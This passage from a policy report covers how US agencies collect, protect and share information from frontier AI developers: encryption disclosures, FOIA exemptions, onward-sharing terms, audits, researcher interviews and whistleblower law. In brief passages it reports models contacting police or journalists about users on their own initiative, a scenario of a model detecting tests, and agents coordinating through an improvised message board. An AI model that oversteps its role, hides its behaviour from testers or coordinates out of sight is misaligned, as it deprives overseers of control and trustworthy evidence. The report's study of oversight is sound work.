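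The AI-ISAC would also serve a different purpose from a briefing channel. It is meant to share threat intelligence across essential services, so it could tell a water company that criminals were using a particular model to find weaknesses in pumps. It probably wouldn't ask OpenAI what its next model can do, and a developer might hesitate to tell such a large group.

Some people who run such centres doubt that AI needs its own. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing ones. IT-ISAC, which serves the information technology industry, would benefit from that choice, but its argument is reasonable. With a new AI centre, a bank that already gets warnings from its own industry's centre would have to watch another source, and many AI-powered attacks will exploit ordinary software flaws. A new centre would make more sense for threats to the models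 themselves, such as attempts to steal their weights, though the Forum already covers those for its members.

### The joint statement on encryption

In December 2026, two competitors addressed the same government concern together. The companies had privately reported weaknesses in encryption, and the public then heard about AI and encryption from several sources in one week. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe what happened:

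- On Monday 30 November, Anthropic said unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical.
- On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA called for faster encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies backed it in a joint statement.
- The same day, the NSA, CISA and ONCD said separately that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

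Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was, and the prices of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on Saturday 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. These weaknesses didn't affect the government's new quantum-resistant standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's other recent papers on encryption. The companies planned to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and their most critical systems sooner.

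A single statement was useful here because people could easily confuse the two sets of findings. If each company had described the weaknesses in its own words, readers might have taken every difference as a sign of disagreement or another flaw. The companies had also consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. The White House promoted their statement alongside one from Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force.

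But the statement was written to calm the public, and it leaves out most of what an agency would need. The companies didn't name the affected encryption methods or say how much computing power an attack would take, and they withheld their techniques and the exact dates of their discoveries. Google didn't join the statement, although it had reportedly told officials about similar progress. A Treasury official who had to decide which banking systems to upgrade first would still have to get the details from the NSA or each company.

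## Protecting shared information and checking that it is complete

A Treasury official might get the details of the encryption weaknesses from the NSA in an afternoon, but only if the NSA is allowed to share them. Every plan for agencies to ask a company only once depends on the same permission, because if the office that collects an answer can't share it, the other agencies still have to ask the company themselves.

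Companies have reasons to resist onward sharing, in which the office that received their information passes it to others. Each new recipient could leak the information. A plaintiff might use it in a lawsuit, and a regulator might use it to justify a fine or a stricter rule. Some of this risk exists anyway, because agencies that would have requested the same briefing themselves get the information either way. But when one office distributes the answer, the company no longer decides what each agency hears and may not know who has a copy. Good terms for onward sharing can restore much of that control.

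### What American law protects

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the agency obtained from someone outside the federal government. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that information is confidential at least when a business keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A company should therefore get that promise in writing before a briefing.

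This exemption covers what a company tells CAISI but may not cover what CAISI finds in its own tests, because CAISI didn't obtain those results from anyone. NIST can withhold some of these results for up to five years if it signs a cooperative research agreement.

An agency can also agree to non-disclosure terms. These can't override public-records law or stop a court from demanding a document, but they do bind the agency that signed them. They are therefore most effective at preventing that agency from sharing information with other agencies, which coordination requires.

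Classification keeps information from anyone without a clearance and a need to know it. But the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a company can't get its own test results classified just because they are sensitive. Nuclear weapons design is an exception, because the law restricts it no matter who develops it. Classification would also be a poor choice for the test of the simulated company network, because CISA wants to warn people at power companies, and many of them have no clearance.

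A less familiar option is protected critical-infrastructure information, a status Congress created in 2002. A company voluntarily sends CISA information about the security of essential services and asks for the protection. If CISA accepts, federal and state public-records laws don't apply to the submission, and regulators and plaintiffs can't use it directly against the company. They can use the same facts if they obtain them elsewhere. The result of the network test could well qualify, but a company's plans for its next training run probably wouldn't.

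None of this protects the company's own copy. Someone who sues the developer can demand its test results and its notes of calls with officials. Most federal appeals courts also hold that once a company shows a privileged legal document to one agency, it can't refuse to show the document to others. The company's lawyers will therefore want to keep their analysis of an incident out of any briefing.

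### OpenAI's request for an exemption

In October 2025, Lehane requested an exemption from public-records law for "sensitive technical data" that companies voluntarily share with CAISI and its partner agencies. He argued that this would encourage cooperation "while preserving transparency where it matters", but didn't say which data would count as sensitive. The White House can support such an exemption, but Congress would have to create it.

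Much of what companies say in briefings is probably already exempt from disclosure. The White House science office blacked out most of what it gave Protect Democracy, which suggests that officials can already withhold information. The request makes more sense for CAISI's own test results. Granting it would also reassure a company whose data had reached several agencies, since each agency now decides for itself whether to release the records when someone asks for them.

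Under a broad exemption, the public might never learn that officials had known about a danger and done nothing. A narrower exemption could cover test methods and unfixed weaknesses for a few years, while leaving the date and general conclusion of each test open to public records requests.

### Legal advice against weapons-related tests

Egan and colleagues report that lawyers warned a developer against weapons-related government tests because of possible liability and regulation. Their only source is a participant in a May 2025 roundtable, whom the meeting's rules did not allow them to identify. They don't name the developer or say whether it followed the advice. This is thin evidence that developers in general avoid such tests, and Anthropic was already working with the National Nuclear Security Administration.

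The advice is easy to understand, though. Suppose a government test shows that a model gives useful help with making a nerve agent. The company then has a dated record that it knew of the danger. If it releases the model and someone uses it to hurt people, a plaintiff's lawyer will ask for that record first. Without the test, the company could say it hadn't known, although a court might decide that it should have known.

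Export law adds another difficulty, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as an export even when it happens in California. Lehane asked for general permission for safety work on such weapons, so that vetted staff wouldn't have to wait for licences.

Openness can also hurt a company's reputation. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 often tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists when its prompts encouraged it to take the initiative. The company drew criticism, but Egan and colleagues point out that several competitors' models sometimes did the same in later tests.

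Congress could protect the act of sharing by barring plaintiffs and regulators from using a briefing as evidence, while letting them prove the same facts in other ways, as it did for critical-infrastructure information. This protection would be much narrower than the relief from state safety laws that OpenAI requested. A June 2026 discussion draft in the House would extend existing liability protections for companies that share information about cyber threats, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Those protections would help a developer share information about a hacking tool, but probably not about a nerve agent.

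### Terms for passing an answer on

A request should state its terms from the start so that the company's lawyers don't have to guess them. The terms for CISA's question about the simulated network might look like this.

| Term | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | CISA will use the answer to decide whether to warn power companies before the model's release, and what to tell them. |
| Recipients | CISA's energy team, CAISI's evaluators and the NSA team reviewing the model will receive it. CISA will ask before adding anyone, and the developer will reply within two working days. |
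| Permitted uses | CISA may describe the danger and useful defences to power companies. It will not name the developer or explain the method of attack. |
| Retention | Recipients will delete the answer after 12 months, except for anything that federal records law requires them to keep. |
| Enforcement | Recipients will not give the answer to staff who investigate or fine developers, unless it contains evidence of a crime or an immediate danger to life. |
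| Corrections | If the developer finds an error, it will tell CISA, which will tell every recipient. |
| Limits | CISA may have to give the answer to Congress or a court. |

The term on enforcement is likely to cause the most argument. Companies will say more if they don't expect to be fined for what they disclose. Aviation has a similar arrangement. Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally agrees not to use the reports to punish them. NASA also removes the pilots' names, but anonymity would be harder to provide for frontier developers because there are so few of them. A company might also brief a friendly office about a violation in the hope of keeping it from regulators. The draft limits this risk by restricting only the answer, so the state attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI, for example, could still demand its logs.

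A vague term in an agreement can block a result that everyone wants to share. Suppose CAISI's agreement with the developer says only that it may give results to "relevant agencies for national security purposes". CISA asks CAISI for the result, 9 successes in 20 attempts. CAISI's lawyer isn't sure that warning a private power company is a national security purpose, so CAISI asks the developer. The policy team has no objection, but the developer's lawyers thought the phrase meant only the agencies that had helped run the test. They ask whether CISA will name the company. Nobody has decided that yet, and CISA's two weeks run out while the lawyers discuss it.

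Nobody in this example wanted to keep the number from CISA, and under the draft terms CAISI could have sent it on the first day. Egan and colleagues see a similar problem with classified information, where strict need-to-know rules can make officials too cautious about sharing.

A precise term can also be too narrow. In June 2026, U.S. Representative Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information about AI security risks. The exemption would apply only to information they exchange "exclusively" for a covered security purpose. If a company used a competitor's warning to fix its model and then advertised the improvement, its lawyers might worry that the exchange no longer met that requirement. Replacing "exclusively" with "mainly" would be safer for the company but would make the exemption easier to abuse.

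### How a single channel hides omissions

An answer can reach the right people and still be incomplete, because the company decides who speaks at a briefing and which tests they describe. Omissions are usually innocent, since nobody can cover everything in an hour. But a company can also leave out that a safeguard failed without saying anything false.

If ten agencies hold separate briefings, each can ask the company difficult questions, and two of them may notice that they heard different things. With a single channel, the company has to satisfy only one office, which may have reasons not to press. Egan and colleagues note that CAISI depends on good relations with developers because they share information voluntarily. The White House or the NSA's secrecy rules may also keep what CAISI learns from other agencies.

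### Independent tests and audits

Testing is the best way to check what a company says about a model's abilities. UK AISI, for example, could test for itself how well GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a network instead of relying on OpenAI's claims.

Tests reveal much less about what happens inside a company. Testing a finished model wouldn't have shown that 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board, and it doesn't show how many employees can copy the model's weights. Someone has to examine the company's records to learn these things.

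The Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft, would require audits by organisations that CAISI licenses. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, developers would have to report any potential hazard an auditor found or pay up to $1 million. The article also describes industry objections to the audits and data-sharing rules. Audits would be more useful to officials if auditors could choose which records to open, because a company that chose for them could leave out information, as it can in a briefing.

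### Monthly interviews with researchers

Officials could also talk regularly to the people who build the models. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) or CISA interview employees at frontier developers, as inspectors do in nuclear security and aviation. It also proposed a hotline with staff who understand AI emergencies, and government auditors based inside the companies.

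In one of their scenarios, a model can tell when it is being tested, so good results no longer prove much. Some employees are worried but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. A regular interview would give them someone to tell. It would also make talking to the government less conspicuous, because if most of the team had spoken to CAISI, a manager couldn't infer much from a particular researcher having done so.

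Monthly interviews at the top three to five developers would take little staff time. If CAISI interviewed four researchers a month at each of five companies, for an hour each, each company would spend 48 hours a year, less than the 60 it would spend on two ordinary requests in the earlier example. CAISI would conduct 240 interviews a year. At six hours each, including preparation and notes, they would take 1,440 hours, or most of one employee's working year.

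For the interviews to be worth having, CAISI should choose the researchers itself, partly at random, and speak to them without a manager in the room. It should ask everyone a few identical questions, such as what surprised them that month and what officials should be asking about. Companies would reasonably worry that a researcher might reveal a trade secret by accident, so the terms for onward sharing should cover interviews too. Even then, some researchers will say little, because they own shares in the company or fear for their jobs.

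### Whistleblower protection

That fear has some basis. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That year, anonymous employees also told the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's contracts required them to notify the company if they communicated with regulators. Egan and colleagues report that OpenAI released former employees from these agreements after public criticism. A company with such a rule would know which employees might be contradicting its briefings.

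No single federal law covers all whistleblowers. Government employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific" danger, but the laws for private companies mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as financial fraud. An employee who reveals that their company lied to an agency therefore has a stronger claim to protection than one who reveals that it left something out, because the omission may not be illegal.

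The California Legislature's *SB 53* goes a little further. It protects employees who report a violation of the law or a catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it mainly covers staff whose job is to manage serious safety risks. Sayidali and colleagues also note that a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A researcher who foresaw the break-in at Hugging Face might not have been protected.

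Congress has several proposals that would lower this threshold or widen the protection:

- The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger even if the company had broken no law. It went to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions.
- In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and included contractors.
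- The Great American AI Act has its own whistleblower section.
- In October 2026 three House members introduced a bill for people who disclose wrongdoing at workplaces under the FTC's jurisdiction, according to the Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

The first three were still proposals in late August, when Sayidali and colleagues thought the defence bill had the best chance of a vote. Anyone advising an employee should check whether the bill's final text includes the amendment. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, also wants Congress to ban confidentiality agreements that impede reporting, and to protect people who go public when other channels have failed. The ban matters most for briefings, because an employee who has signed such an agreement may stay silent without finding out whether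 a court would enforce it.

### Comparing companies and asking through Congress

An official who asks several developers the same question can see who left something out. If four companies describe attempts to steal their model weights and the fifth reports none, the fifth may have excellent security, or it may have failed to detect the attempts.

But comparing companies' briefings can make the more honest company look worse. In 2025 an official who compared what companies had said about their models contacting the police might have concluded that only Anthropic had the problem. Testers found that other companies' models did the same in similar situations. A difference between two briefings is therefore a good reason to run the same test on both companies' models, but not to blame the company that said more. Comparing briefings also can't reveal a danger that every company has missed.

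Legislators are useful because they don't depend on a developer for access to its next model. Casar could publicly list what OpenAI's reply had left out, which CAISI might have hesitated to do. But a public letter makes a company cautious, and few congressional offices have staff who can judge a technical answer. A committee could avoid both problems by holding a closed session after asking CAISI what the company had already told it. This is another reason to mention Congress in the terms for onward sharing.

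### Which duplicate requests to keep

All of this is an argument for letting more than one office ask. Suppose a company's account leaves out a serious problem, and any one questioner has a 30% chance of asking the question that brings it out. If the questioners work independently, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − 0.7ⁿ

This gives 30% for one questioner, 51% for two, 66% for three and 83% for five. But if all five send the same questionnaire to the same policy team, the chance stays at about 30% and the company answers the same questions five times. Even when the questioners are independent, the second adds 21 percentage points and the fifth only 7, so two or three independent questioners provide most of the benefit.

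People who favour a single channel can accept this and reply that governments should deliberately choose which questions to ask twice. Agencies that don't know about each other's requests mostly repeat the obvious questions, such as when a model will be released. It would be better to ask those once and use the time saved to double-check the few answers that would do the most harm if they were wrong.

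It's a good reply, but a company can prepare for a check it expects, and the office that plans the checks may avoid any that could embarrass it. At least one way of checking should therefore stay outside that office's control. Congress and the states already provide some.

A second request is probably a waste of the company's time unless the answer could realistically differ from the first and someone will compare the two. An official can check both conditions before sending it.

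| Second request | Could the answer differ? | Will anyone compare? | Worth sending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Treasury asks the policy team for a release date that CAISI already has | Hardly | No | No |
| CAISI repeats a cyber test that the company has described | Yes | Yes, CAISI has both results | Yes |
| CAISI asks a researcher about an incident that the policy team has covered in a briefing | Yes | Only if the interviewer has seen notes of the briefing | Yes, with the notes |
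| Five agencies send one questionnaire to the same person | Hardly | Perhaps | No, one copy will do |

The Great American AI Act would make developers report safety incidents to both federal and state regulators, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Sending the same text to both would let a state official act if the federal one ignores the report, and it would take the company almost no extra effort. But the second copy wouldn't help anyone check the company's account.
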